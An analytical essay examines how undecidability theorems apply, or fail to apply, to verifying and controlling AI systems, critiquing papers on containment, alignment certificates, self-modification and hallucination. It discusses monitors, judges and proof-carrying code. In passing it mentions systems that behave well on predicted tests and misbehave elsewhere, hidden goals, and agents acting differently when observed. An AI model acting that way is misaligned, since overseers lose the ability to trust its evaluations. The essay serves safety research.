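This verifier always stops and never certifies a harmful program. A better verifier could do arithmetic and also certify the third program. No verifier can handle every case of the fourth, but an operator who runs only certified programs will never run a harmful one.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people will have to accept a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. A verifier that may answer "unknown" can avoid certifying any harmful program as safe, but the operator will then turn away some harmless programs.

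In the forum discussion *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, the original poster argues that one AI could not learn another's decision-making rules from its source code, because Rice's theorem rules out a reliable method for arbitrary code. One reply points to Idris and Coq, programming languages already in use that can check automatically that a program will halt. A co-author of the CSER response objects that the poster's reasoning would imply that nobody can show anything about any program.

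Coq (now called Rocq) gets this guarantee by rejecting programs it cannot handle. For example, it rejects the usual definition of quicksort, which splits a list into smaller and larger items and then sorts each part in the same way. Quicksort always halts because the parts keep getting shorter, but Coq does not detect this automatically, so the programmer has to supply a proof or write the program differently. The poster is right that no method works for arbitrary code, and a program could exploit this to hide its rules. But an AI that needed to be trusted could write its code so that others could check it.

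In the model that Alfonseca and colleagues use, a guard could prevent harm without predicting anything. It would let a program run and stop it just before it called HarmHumans(), so HaltHarm would harm nobody, whether or not T halts. Containment is incomputable in the paper because Control must decide before the program runs. But the guard works only because harm is a single labeled operation. Real actions have no such label, and an action that looks harmless now may cause harm later.

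### Systems designed for proof

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They dismiss it for superintelligence because a superintelligent system would use Turing-complete programming languages, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. The point about languages is weak because people have verified important programs written in C, which is as powerful as any other programming language.

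One of these is seL4, an operating system kernel, the central program that controls which parts of a computer other programs can use. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C meet its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years. They designed the kernel with the proof in mind and avoided features of C that are hard to reason about, such as calls to functions that are chosen only when the program runs.

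The proof implies that every request to the kernel eventually gets a response, even though the programs running on it may run forever. A later proof showed that these programs cannot change memory they have no permission to change. The kernel can therefore run any program and still have a proven safety property, which the argument from Rice's theorem seems to rule out. However, the 2009 proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code work correctly.

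CompCert, a verified compiler for C, shows how a proof can cover a system with an untrusted part. An unverified program proposes which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots, and a verified checker either accepts the proposal or stops the compilation. The check does not depend on how the program produced the proposal. An AI system could likewise be the untrusted part, writing software together with a proof that a trusted checker can examine.

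Melo and colleagues want to build AI models in a similar way, by starting with a few components that have a desired property and combining them only through operations that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems with the property, and nobody has to verify them afterwards. In their simplest example, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, and a final step changes any output below 0 to 0 and any output above 1 to 1. The result is always between 0 and 1, whatever the weights are. This is a guarantee about a trained network, but it doesn't ensure that the estimate is accurate.

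### The case for the defence

Defenders of the argument have better replies than citing Rice's theorem. One is that nobody writes a trained network with a proof in mind. Training improves performance on examples but does not establish correct behaviour on all other inputs. The seL4 team could change its code whenever a proof became too difficult, but a developer who has just trained a language model has no comparable way to rewrite it.

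Defenders can also say that the distinction between a class and an instance is of limited use, because a developer does not know in advance which network training will produce. This is a good reason to want a general verifier, but the verifier only has to cover the networks that training could produce, which are a much narrower class than all programs. If the architecture and number format are fixed, that class is finite, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. Whether its members are hard to verify in practice is an empirical question.

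Another reply is that a strict verifier might reject every system worth having. An operator who required a proof of harmlessness could not run any current language model, because existing tools cannot verify even much simpler properties of networks that large. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but thinks that building only such software, instead of generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive. If so, a company that insists on proof may lose its customers to less strict competitors.

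In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that may decline to answer but never makes a false claim. They prove that if people can assume this about the system, there are problems that a human can easily solve and the system cannot. For example, a program could ask the system whether the program itself will halt, then run forever if the system says yes and halt otherwise. Either "yes" or "no" would be false, so the system has to decline to answer, and the program halts. A person who trusts the system can work this out, but the system cannot answer "yes" without making that answer false.

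This limits systems that are never wrong, but it is only weak evidence that they would be useless. Programs that query a system about themselves and then do the opposite are easy to avoid. An earlier version, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), uses "safe" to mean that a system makes no false claims, not that it does no harm.

The most serious reply, made in the forum post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that proofs apply to mathematical models and not directly to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that certain faults in the code would not occur, but not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software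 would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 percent.

Living things are even harder to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, a verifier might need to simulate its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. According to the post, one of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Computers are easier to model, but an ordinary request can crash a server that has an undiscovered bug. To prove that an AI agent will never send such a request, a verifier would need an exact model of every server the agent might contact.

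A commenter on the post replies that it addresses an extreme version of the proposals. Advocates of formal verification have suggested narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot produce certain known pathogens. A verifier can check this without simulating a body, because the forbidden sequences can be listed. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how useful such guarantees are. The machine might still produce a dangerous virus that isn't on the list, and new viruses are among people's greatest fears about advanced AI.

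### The version that survives

A weaker argument avoids these objections:

1. If a verifier always stops and never certifies a harmful program, it fails to certify infinitely many harmless ones.
2. Developers do not design today's most capable AI systems so that someone can prove them harmless.
3. Whether a system causes harm depends on people and machines that nobody can model completely.
4. Therefore, developers should not expect a general verifier to certify whatever capable system their training produces.

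The first premise follows from Rice's theorem. If a verifier missed only finitely many harmless programs, its developers could add those programs as a list of exceptions. It would then certify every harmless program and no others, which the theorem rules out. The premise holds for arbitrary programs with unlimited memory. For systems with finite memory and bounded inputs, one can say only that a verifier that misses nothing may take too long to be practical.

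The other two premises are empirical, and they provide most of the support for the conclusion, which would be almost as plausible without Rice's theorem. Developers could make the second premise false by designing more of their systems to be formally verified, as the seL4 team did. They could also partly avoid the third by seeking guarantees about what a system can access instead of all the harm it might cause.

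## Cases in which undecidability does apply

Some requests meet, or nearly meet, the conditions of the undecidability theorems. Examples include requests for a verdict on every program, on models of every size, on all later versions of a system, or on everything an agent will ever do.

### A correct verdict on every program

Suppose an online marketplace accepts plug-ins for AI agents from anyone and promises to classify each one correctly as safe or unsafe. For plug-ins in a general-purpose language with unlimited memory, Rice's theorem rules this out. The hard cases in the proof are contrived, but an attacker can submit one on purpose. The marketplace can still promise never to approve an unsafe plug-in if it may reject safe ones that it cannot verify.

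A size limit only partly solves the problem. Only finitely many Turing machines have rules that fit into two kilobytes, so a correct table of which ones halt exists. But nobody can prove that any such table is correct from ZFC, the usual axioms of mathematics. In a post on Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) gives 549 states as the apparent record for the smallest known machine whose halting is independent of ZFC, meaning that neither "it halts" nor "it runs forever" can be proved in ZFC. If the machine has two symbols, its rules fit into about 1,650 bytes, so the table would have to include it. A ZFC proof that the table is correct would then settle whether this machine halts, which is impossible.

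### Models of every size

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a developer cannot certify a design once for every size at which it might be built. The argument uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem that truth in all finite structures is undecidable. A structure is a collection of objects with relations between them, and here it represents a possible hardware configuration.

The proof describes a Turing machine's run as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each tape cell. For every machine, one can write a statement with four parts:

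1. The moments and the cells each have an order, with a first one and no loops.
2. In the first row, the machine is in its starting state and the tape contains the input.
3. Each row follows from the one before by the machine's rules. For the earlier machine that replaces ab with cb, one rule becomes: if the state at time t is "seek" and the machine is on cell p, which contains an a, then at time t + 1 the state is "seen", the machine is on cell p + 1, and cell p still contains an a.
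4. In some row, the machine is in its halting state.

That machine halted at step 6 on the input aab, so a grid with seven rows satisfies its statement. If a machine never halts, no finite grid satisfies all four parts of its statement. A machine's statement is therefore false in every finite structure exactly when the machine runs forever.

No algorithm can even list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by running any given machine while searching the list for the statement that it never halts. Eventually, either the machine would halt or the statement would appear.

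The same difficulty arises for families of models of increasing size. A recipe might produce, for every n, a model that simulates the same Turing machine for n steps and writes a forbidden token if the machine has halted by then. Any single model can be checked by running it, but the whole family is safe only if the machine never halts. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary recipe, whether the models it produces are safe at every size.

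Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search can decide whether any fixed finite structure is safe. A company that sells its model in five sizes needs five such checks. To cover every size, it needs a proof, but only about its own recipe.

The five checks may still require too much computation. Gumbau Mezquita makes the stronger claim that, if P differs from PSPACE, some specifications have no verification procedure faster than exponential. This does not follow, because the assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. Some running times, like that of the new algorithms for 3-SAT, are slower than polynomial but faster than exponential.

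Gumbau Mezquita argues that a guarantee must cover every finite configuration because a self-modifying system might turn into any of them. Whether a builder needs such a broad guarantee therefore depends on how the system changes.

### Code that a model writes

Agents often write programs in general-purpose languages and run them. Suppose an agent proposes this Python program:

```
h = 8
c = 0
while c != -1:
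    if h % 2 == 0:
        c += 2
    else:
        c -= 1
    h += h//2
delete_backups()
```

The first eight lines come from BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, a page about a six-state Turing machine. Each pass through the loop adds 2 to c if h is even and subtracts 1 if h is odd. It then increases h by half its value, rounding the half down. The loop ends if there have ever been more than twice as many odd values as even ones.

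| Pass | h | Even or odd | c after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Even | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | Even | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | Even | 6 |
| 4 | 27 | Odd | 5 |
| 5 | 40 | Even | 7 |
| 6 | 60 | Even | 9 |

Nobody knows whether the loop ever ends, so nobody knows whether the program would delete the backups on a computer with unlimited memory. If even and odd values came up at random, like heads and tails in fair coin flips, c would have had a 62 percent chance of ever reaching −1. But people have simulated 2^38 passes, or about 275 billion, and c now exceeds 2^37. Under the same assumption, the chance that c will reach −1 from there is below 10^−28,000,000,000.

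This is strong evidence that the loop runs forever, but the values of h are not random, and mathematicians have no proof. Brubaker's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* compares the problem to the Collatz conjecture, a longstanding puzzle about a similar rule that treats even and odd numbers differently.

A checker that had to answer "safe" or "unsafe" would have to solve this problem. One that can't solve it must reject the program or give up. An open problem may still be solvable, however. For example, one can write a program that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is false. Nobody could say whether such a program would halt until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the AI model Claude. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for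 computer-checkable proofs, and notes that mathematicians could accept it before anyone fully understood it. Better provers will settle more programs of this kind, and undecidability implies only that no single checker will ever settle them all.

### Time limits, restricted languages and supplied proofs

An operator can stop every program after, say, ten seconds. Whether a program deletes the backups within that time is decidable, because a checker can run it on a copy of the system and watch. But no time limit can reveal which of the stopped programs would have run forever.

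Such a limit exists for Turing machines with five states and two symbols that start on a blank tape. According to bbchallenge, it is the 47,176,870 steps mentioned earlier, so any such machine still running after that will never halt. The limit for six states is unknown and would be too large to use in practice. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the current record as more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, where 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. The value of that tower is the number of 10s in a second tower, whose value is the number of 10s in a third.

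Another response is to accept only programs written in a language where each loop must state its maximum number of passes. With a limit of a billion passes, for example, the nine-line program would have to stop, and a checker could find out what it does by running it.

A language in which every program halts cannot express every function that a computer could calculate. If we number all of its programs that take one whole number as input, we can define a function that runs program n on input n and adds 1 to the result. This function has a value for every n because all the programs halt. But no program in the language computes it, because if program k did, its output on input k would have to be 1 more than itself. Few everyday tasks need a function like this, so the loss may be acceptable.

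The third response leaves the language unchanged but requires the model to supply a proof with its code. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for this task, describes verified code as an implementation, a specification and a proof. One of its examples is a search through a list, where a proof that the loop ends can use the fact that the number of unsearched items falls with each pass and cannot drop below zero. The checker only has to confirm the proof, which is much easier than finding it.

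Language models are already good at writing code with proofs that a verifier accepts. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and revises the code and its proof until the verifier accepts both. The system succeeded on 725 of the 782 tasks (92.7 percent) in the DafnyBench benchmark. People had already verified the programs in this benchmark, so the 57 failures are not a sign of undecidability.

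Nobody can currently prove that the last line of the nine-line program is harmless, so an operator with this policy would not run it. An agent with a real task would rarely need such a loop and could usually write something easier to verify.

A proof also protects the operator only from violations of the specification. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis wrote a Lean statement that looks like the conjecture but uses a subtraction that gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative. Because 3 + 3 − 20 equals 0 under this rule, the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the statement for 20, and likewise for every other even number from 6 upwards. Lean correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as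 written is true. If a model writes the specification as well as the code, someone else needs to read the specification.

### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns any program into its next version. The rule always produces a next version, whose behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour.

Suppose that a program is safe if it always gives an answer and the answer is never 5. Each modification adds 1 to all of the program's answers. In the table, T is any Turing machine.

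| Current version | Safe now? | Safe after the next modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Always answers 4 | Yes | No |
| On input n, runs T for n steps, then answers 4 if T has halted and 0 if not | Yes | Only if T never halts |
| Never answers | No | No |

Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for many combinations of a safety property and a modification rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the modification will change its safety status. The theorem requires that a program that never answers be unsafe before and after the modification, and that the modification make at least one safe program unsafe. The example meets both conditions.

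The proof applies Rice's theorem. Whether a program keeps its status depends only on what the program computes. A program that never answers keeps its status, while one that always answers 4 does not. Keeping its status is therefore a non-trivial semantic property, so no algorithm can decide it for all programs.

Gumbau Mezquita draws two stronger conclusions. One is that no algorithm can predict whether the next version will be safe, even when the current version is known to be safe. The theorem does not imply this, because part of the difficulty may be determining whether the current version is safe. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the modification rule removes every answer except the one for input 0. The next version is never safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. But the conclusion holds for some other modification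 rules, including the one that adds 1. Every program in the third row is safe now, and predicting whether its next version will be safe requires solving the halting problem for T.

The other conclusion is that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita takes this to mean that only narrow AI, not general AI, can be certified this way. The program whose first version always answers 6 is a counterexample to the conclusion. Its later versions answer 7, 8, 9 and so on, so its behaviour never stops changing, yet a one-line proof shows that it will never answer 5.

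### A proof for each change

A builder can require a proof for each proposed change and keep the current version if no proof is found. This works without an algorithm that predicts the effect of every modification on every program.

In Gumbau Mezquita's model, an algorithm produces the text of the next version from the text of the current one. The builder can therefore write out the next version and examine it without running it. This counters Gumbau Mezquita's objection that nobody can recompute a certificate before the change, which is when the builder needs it.

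If the new version starts work before the verifier has finished, an uncertified system runs in the meantime. Gumbau Mezquita proves that systems that don't wait can't avoid this gap, and describes waiting as a loss of availability. However, the old version is already certified, so it can keep working while the verifier checks the new one.

A chain of certificates, one for each version, certifies lasting safety if each proof also covers the update procedure. Suppose the first version is safe, and every version may install a successor only with a proof that the successor is safe and will follow the same rule. Then all versions are safe by induction, no matter how many there are or how much they differ. This contradicts Gumbau Mezquita's further claim that a chain of certificates never certifies lasting safety.

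People still have to trust the proof checker and its axioms on other grounds, because sufficiently strong consistent axioms cannot prove their own consistency. A builder can keep the checker outside the part of the system that may change, so that people need to establish this trust only once.

The system will have to forgo some safe improvements because it cannot prove them safe. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges this, and also that the theorem may no longer apply if a system can choose only from a small set of permitted changes. Today's language models would have to forgo almost every weight update, because almost none would come with a proof of safety. Such proofs would be rare because it is difficult to verify a particular network, and this would be true even if the general question were decidable.

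### Supervisors and tests

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI supervise the first, and a third supervise the second, would lead to an endless chain of supervisors. The argument is that a supervisor able to fully assess a general AI must be at least as expressive as that AI, so whether the supervisor will remain reliable is also undecidable.

This overlooks the difference between finding a proof and checking one. The supervised AI can find the proof, which is the hard part, and a checker that never modifies itself can be far simpler than either AI. The argument is stronger against supervisors that judge an AI's work without proofs, but even then it shows only that no general procedure can certify every supervisor.

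The paper's last theorem concerns verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs and approve the system if that behaviour is safe. For every such verifier, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of unsafe programs that pass every check. For example, if the verifier tests the inputs 0 to 10, the program behaves well on those and misbehaves from 11 onwards. When the verifier adds 11, the next version misbehaves from 12 onwards.

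This is a serious problem for testing, particularly if a system can predict the tests. But Gumbau Mezquita applies the conclusion to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. A verifier that reads the code does not need to inspect every input. It can establish from the code that a program written to always answer 6 will do so, and it can find the line that compares the input with 10.

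### Guarantees without a time limit

Undecidability can also apply to an agent that doesn't change its own code, if its operator adds storage whenever the agent runs out. Qiao and colleagues proved that agents with unlimited memory are Turing-complete, so no algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it will ever take a given forbidden action.

A guarantee for a stated number of steps avoids this problem. If an agent writes at most 1,000 tokens per step, it can write at most a million tokens in its first 1,000 steps, so for those steps it is a finite machine, no matter how much storage the operator would add later. If it is deterministic and receives no input, a checker can run it for 1,000 steps and see what it does.

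If the agent receives outside input, the checker has to consider every possible sequence of inputs. With four possible replies at each step, there are about a million sequences for 10 steps and about 10^60 for 100. The question is decidable for any fixed number of steps, but exhaustive checking soon becomes impractical as that number grows.

Repeatedly raising the number of steps checked cannot guarantee that an agent is safe for all time, because this search can only confirm that an agent is unsafe.

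The nine-line program illustrates the difference. The simulation showed that the loop does not end within 2^38 passes. Since c was above 2^37 at that point and falls by at most 1 per pass, the loop cannot end within the next 2^37 passes either. The loop is therefore guaranteed to run for at least about 412 billion passes, although nobody has simulated the last third of them.

The guarantee also covers every computer with less than 30 gigabytes of storage. The value of h grows by a factor of about 1.5 per pass, which adds about 0.585 bits each time, so after 412 billion passes h alone would fill 30 gigabytes. A smaller computer will run out of space before the program can reach the line that deletes the backups. If someone keeps adding storage, it is again an open question whether the program will reach that line.

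Some guarantees that hold forever are easy to prove, even for a program with unlimited storage. In the same program, h starts at 8 and never decreases, so it will never be less than 8. The proof only has to show that the condition holds at the start and that no pass through the loop can break it. An agent's designer can aim for safety conditions like this, for instance by sending every outgoing message through a filter that the agent cannot change.

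Without such a proof, an operator can make the guarantee renewable. A checker certifies the agent for its next million steps from its current state, and the agent stops at the end of that period unless the checker has certified the next one. This may stop an agent that would have remained safe, but the agent never takes a step without a guarantee.

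## How alignment papers cite these results

Alignment is the goal of making AI systems act as people intend. Alignment papers often cite Rice's theorem or a Turing-completeness proof in a sentence or two and then base an argument on it. If the citation leaves out one of the result's conditions, the argument may not apply to the systems it is about.

### A trilemma for alignment certificates

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, presents a trilemma for any procedure meant to certify that an AI system is aligned. Such a verifier can be any two of sound, complete and tractable (able to finish in polynomial time), but not all three. Gumbau Mezquita also rules out a verifier with all three properties.

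The first version of Agarwal's paper, from March 2026, lists several proofs that transformers are Turing-complete and, on that basis, applies Rice's theorem to modern transformers. It also mentions the proofs' conditions, such as unlimited precision for one and a long enough context for another. A deployed model has fixed numerical precision and a fixed context window, so these proofs do not show that Rice's theorem applies to it.

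In a remark in the revised version, from May 2026, Agarwal writes that the relevant result for deployed language models is that checking ReLU networks is NP-hard. It follows that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time verifier is both sound and complete for every ReLU network.

Another problem with the March version was its assumption that alignment depends partly on a network's internals, so that two networks could compute the same function but differ in alignment. Many networks can compute the same function. For example, reordering the 512 units of a hidden layer gives about 10^1166 networks that behave identically. But if alignment can differ between networks that compute the same function, it is not a semantic property, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it. The May version removes this contradiction by defining alignment by the function alone, but a network with a hidden goal that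 never affects its output now counts as aligned.

Both versions state that a verifier can be sound and complete if it may take as long as it needs. That is true for ReLU networks, and Agarwal names two tools, Reluplex and Marabou, that work this way. But the paper also proves that alignment is undecidable for Turing-complete architectures. A verifier in Agarwal's sense has to answer "aligned" or "unaligned", and no algorithm can do this correctly for every system in an undecidable class. A verifier for these architectures therefore has to give up either soundness or completeness, however long it runs.

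### Testing a system and reading its weights

Agarwal argues that a fast, sound verifier cannot be complete. Like Gumbau Mezquita's argument about programs that pass every test, this argument is about evidence. The paper illustrates it with a classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned classifier with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 give different outputs only when x is between 0.04 and 0.06, so testing 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 cannot tell them apart.

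Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, not just its answers. Such a verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05, which makes it sound, complete and fast in the example meant to show that no verifier can be all three. The argument holds only for verifiers that treat the system as a black box.

Agarwal's own experiment uses a method that analyzes the network's weights. The network has two inputs and 32 hidden units, and Agarwal trained it to output at least 0.5 for every input in a certain square. Interval bound propagation, which calculates a guaranteed lower bound on the output, certified smaller squares covering up to 49 percent of that square. For those covering 64 percent or more, it was inconclusive. Each certificate covers every point in its square, although the method tested no points individually.

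Agarwal takes the failure on the full square as confirmation of the theorem, but it shows only that this method's bounds are loose. The 32 units divide the plane of possible inputs into at most 529 regions, and the network is linear on each, so a program could check them all exactly. The network was also correct on only 95 percent of a grid of test points, so the property may be false on the full square, in which case a sound verifier should not certify it.

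The argument about evidence works better for published safety claims, which mostly do come from testing. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal points out that this figure was measured on one set of test prompts and doesn't limit how the model might behave elsewhere. That is also true of finite models, and it doesn't depend on an undecidability theorem.

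### Systems that must halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to AI models. They prove that no algorithm can determine, for an arbitrary model, whether a judge, a program that decides whether each output is acceptable, will accept all the model's outputs. A model here can be any program, including one that needs unlimited memory. They stress that the result depends on the model being arbitrary. The 2025 journal version keeps this argument and adds comparisons with current training methods and agents.

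Both versions also propose that AI systems should be guaranteed to halt. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that deployed language models already have this guarantee, because the software cuts off a reply after a fixed number of steps even if the model never writes its end token. The proposal therefore adds nothing for single replies. It does not make verification much easier either. In their decidable case, the input has L bits, and a verifier can check all 2^L inputs. With L = 100, that is about 10^30 inputs, and limiting the length of each run does not reduce that number.

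Agents are different because their software can call the model repeatedly with no built-in limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops the whole agent after a certain number of steps. This usefully limits how much an agent can do before someone looks at the results. But they justify it by saying that the judge can only evaluate a finished output, and that requires only each step to end, not the whole agent. If an agent answers e-mails indefinitely, for example, the judge can check each message before the software sends it.

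The judge is the more useful part of the proposal. Like the trusted filter for secrets described earlier, it can replace unacceptable outputs with a harmless standard answer. Melo and colleagues concede that the difficult part is writing a judge that captures what people want.

Another way to make a system halt, which both versions suggest, is to give it an objective that penalises running time. The journal version adds formulas for this, including:

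U = R(s) − α · e^(βt)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, t is the running time, and α and β are constants. If no reward exceeds 100, α is 1 and β is 0.01 per step, then from step 461 onwards the penalty is greater than any possible reward. Melo and colleagues write that this guarantees halting, but the guarantee holds only if the system pursues this objective. Whether a trained system pursues the objective people gave it is the inner alignment problem, which they prove undecidable for arbitrary models. A counter that stops the program at step 461 halts it whatever the system's goals are.

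Melo and colleagues cite similar undecidability arguments about controlling AI, monitoring it and ensuring that it complies with ethical rules. They also cite *Impossibility Results in AI*, a 2023 survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, for further limits on what can be discerned about an arbitrary AI system. Here too, "arbitrary" means that the results are about classes of systems, not a particular model.

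### A citation with a caveat

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) relies on Agarwal's paper and several other hardness results. Großmann accurately reports that deciding a non-trivial alignment property is NP-hard for feedforward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete architectures. Großmann adds that such worst-case results do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

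The summary leaves out Agarwal's remark that deployed language models are not Turing-complete in the required sense. Since people often call transformers Turing-complete, a reader could easily assume the undecidability result covers the models in use today. Großmann also cites the EXPSPACE-completeness result by Bergsträßer and colleagues and mentions that it concerns unique hard attention, but doesn't mention that it allows inputs of any length.

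Großmann defends using worst-case results because a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult cases. This argument has the same weakness as Yao's. A guarantee about one model has to cover that model's worst input, whereas the hardness theorems are about the worst models in a class.

Großmann writes in a heading that alignment "is not solvable", but in the text defends the weaker claim that general guarantees are unavailable when systems operate in open-ended conditions. Most of the support for this claim doesn't involve computability, so the argument would lose little without the undecidability results. For example, Großmann cites evidence that training optimises imperfect stand-ins for what people want, and that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know someone is observing them. Großmann also cites Alfonseca and colleagues on the undecidability of harm, and a 2026 paper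 by Ball and colleagues on settings in which filtering a model's outputs is computationally intractable, which is a weaker claim than undecidability.

### A truth built to contradict the model

Some of the most widely repeated claims of this kind are about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to prove that nobody can eliminate them. They define a "formal world" by a function f that gives the only correct output for each input. A model hallucinates in this world if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong output for at least one input.

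The proof constructs f, the function that gives the correct answers, so that its values differ from the models' answers. Suppose three models answer three questions with whole numbers. The correct answer to question 1 is one more than model 1's answer. For question 2, it is one more than the larger of the answers from models 1 and 2, and for question 3, one more than the largest answer from all three.

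| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Model 3 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Correct answer | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Model 1 is wrong on every question, model 2 from question 2 onwards, and model 3 from question 3 onwards. The same construction works for an infinite list of models and questions if an algorithm can generate the list. Every model on the list then gets infinitely many questions wrong, and f is still computable. Each stage in a model's training gets its own row.

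The theorem is trivial for a single finished model, because whatever the model answers, some function gives a different answer. A pocket calculator, for example, hallucinates in a formal world where 2 + 2 is 5. The theorem's only substantial consequence is that no training procedure given only examples of questions and answers can learn every computable function.

Xu and colleagues conclude that because the formal world is part of the real world, real models will always hallucinate. This inference is the weakest step in their argument. They show that every model gets some function f wrong, but the facts people ask about, such as capitals and birthdays, were not chosen to contradict the model.

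Xu and colleagues do give some natural examples, such as listing every string of n letters in which each letter is an a or a b. There are 2^n such strings, over a billion for n = 30, so no model with a normal output limit can write the list at that length. A model can reply that the list is too long, but under their formal definition this is still a hallucination, because each prompt has only one correct output. Later they say that a model that never answers never hallucinates, which fits the ordinary meaning of the word but not their definition.

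The theorem also assumes infinitely many possible inputs and no time limit, whereas a deployed model has finitely many possible prompts. If the correct answers fit within the model's output limit, a finite table can contain all of them, and the proof does not rule out a model that matches the table. The table would be too large to build, but that is a practical obstacle rather than a consequence of computability theory.

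Xu and colleagues say that their main theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about f from a source other than its training examples, such as a database. This is correct if the database's contents depend on the truth, as they do when people keep correcting them. A fixed code interpreter does not create the same exception, because the model and the interpreter together are another computable system, and the proof can construct an f that the combined system gets wrong.

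The conditions become less visible as other writers repeat the result. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) first notes that the theorem concerns computable models in a formal world, but when discussing practical implications it describes hallucination as an innate limitation "rooted in the very nature of computability".

### Infinitely many errors can be rare

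Xu and colleagues anticipate the objection that the errors might be negligible and reply that there are infinitely many of them. But an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. Suppose someone picks a positive whole number at random, choosing 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but the probability of picking one is 1/2^20, or about one in a million.

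In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that for some ground truth, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. But they prove that for any ground truth and any distribution of questions, a training procedure can make the probability of a wrong answer arbitrarily small, given enough correct training data.

The procedure in the proof memorises the answer to every question in the training data and returns an empty answer to all others. With enough data, it will almost certainly have seen every short question that people are likely to ask, and long questions are rare. With an alphabet of 27 characters and questions of up to 20 characters, the formula requires more than 10^30 examples. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical and show that, without further assumptions about language, no procedure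 could succeed with much less data in the worst case.

Their theorem therefore shows that Xu and colleagues' theorem cannot explain a high error rate, though it does not show that real models can reach a low one. If a model often gives false answers, the cause must be its data or its algorithm, including limits on computation.

Two of their assumptions matter for safety. The first is that questions in use come from the same distribution as the training questions, which is false if an attacker searches for inputs that the model gets wrong. The second is that a small probability of error is negligible, which depends on how many people use the model. Großmann argues that rare failures add up. At an error rate of one in a million, a model that answers a billion questions a day would make about 1,000 errors a day.

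### Declining to answer

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about a research paper of the same name, lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception, on the grounds that a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |

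The two models answer about the same share of questions correctly, but the one that declines more often makes roughly a third as many errors. When it does answer, it is right 46 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the other. Declining to answer can therefore greatly reduce errors, though this model is still wrong on a quarter of all questions.

Xu and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". That is true, but that world may not be ours. A calculator correctly answers sums that nobody has entered before. A system that used a calculator for sums and said "I don't know" to everything else would never be wrong in the real world, and with enough memory it would answer infinitely many new questions.

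*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) also argues that some errors are to be expected, but for statistical reasons. The argument concerns base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

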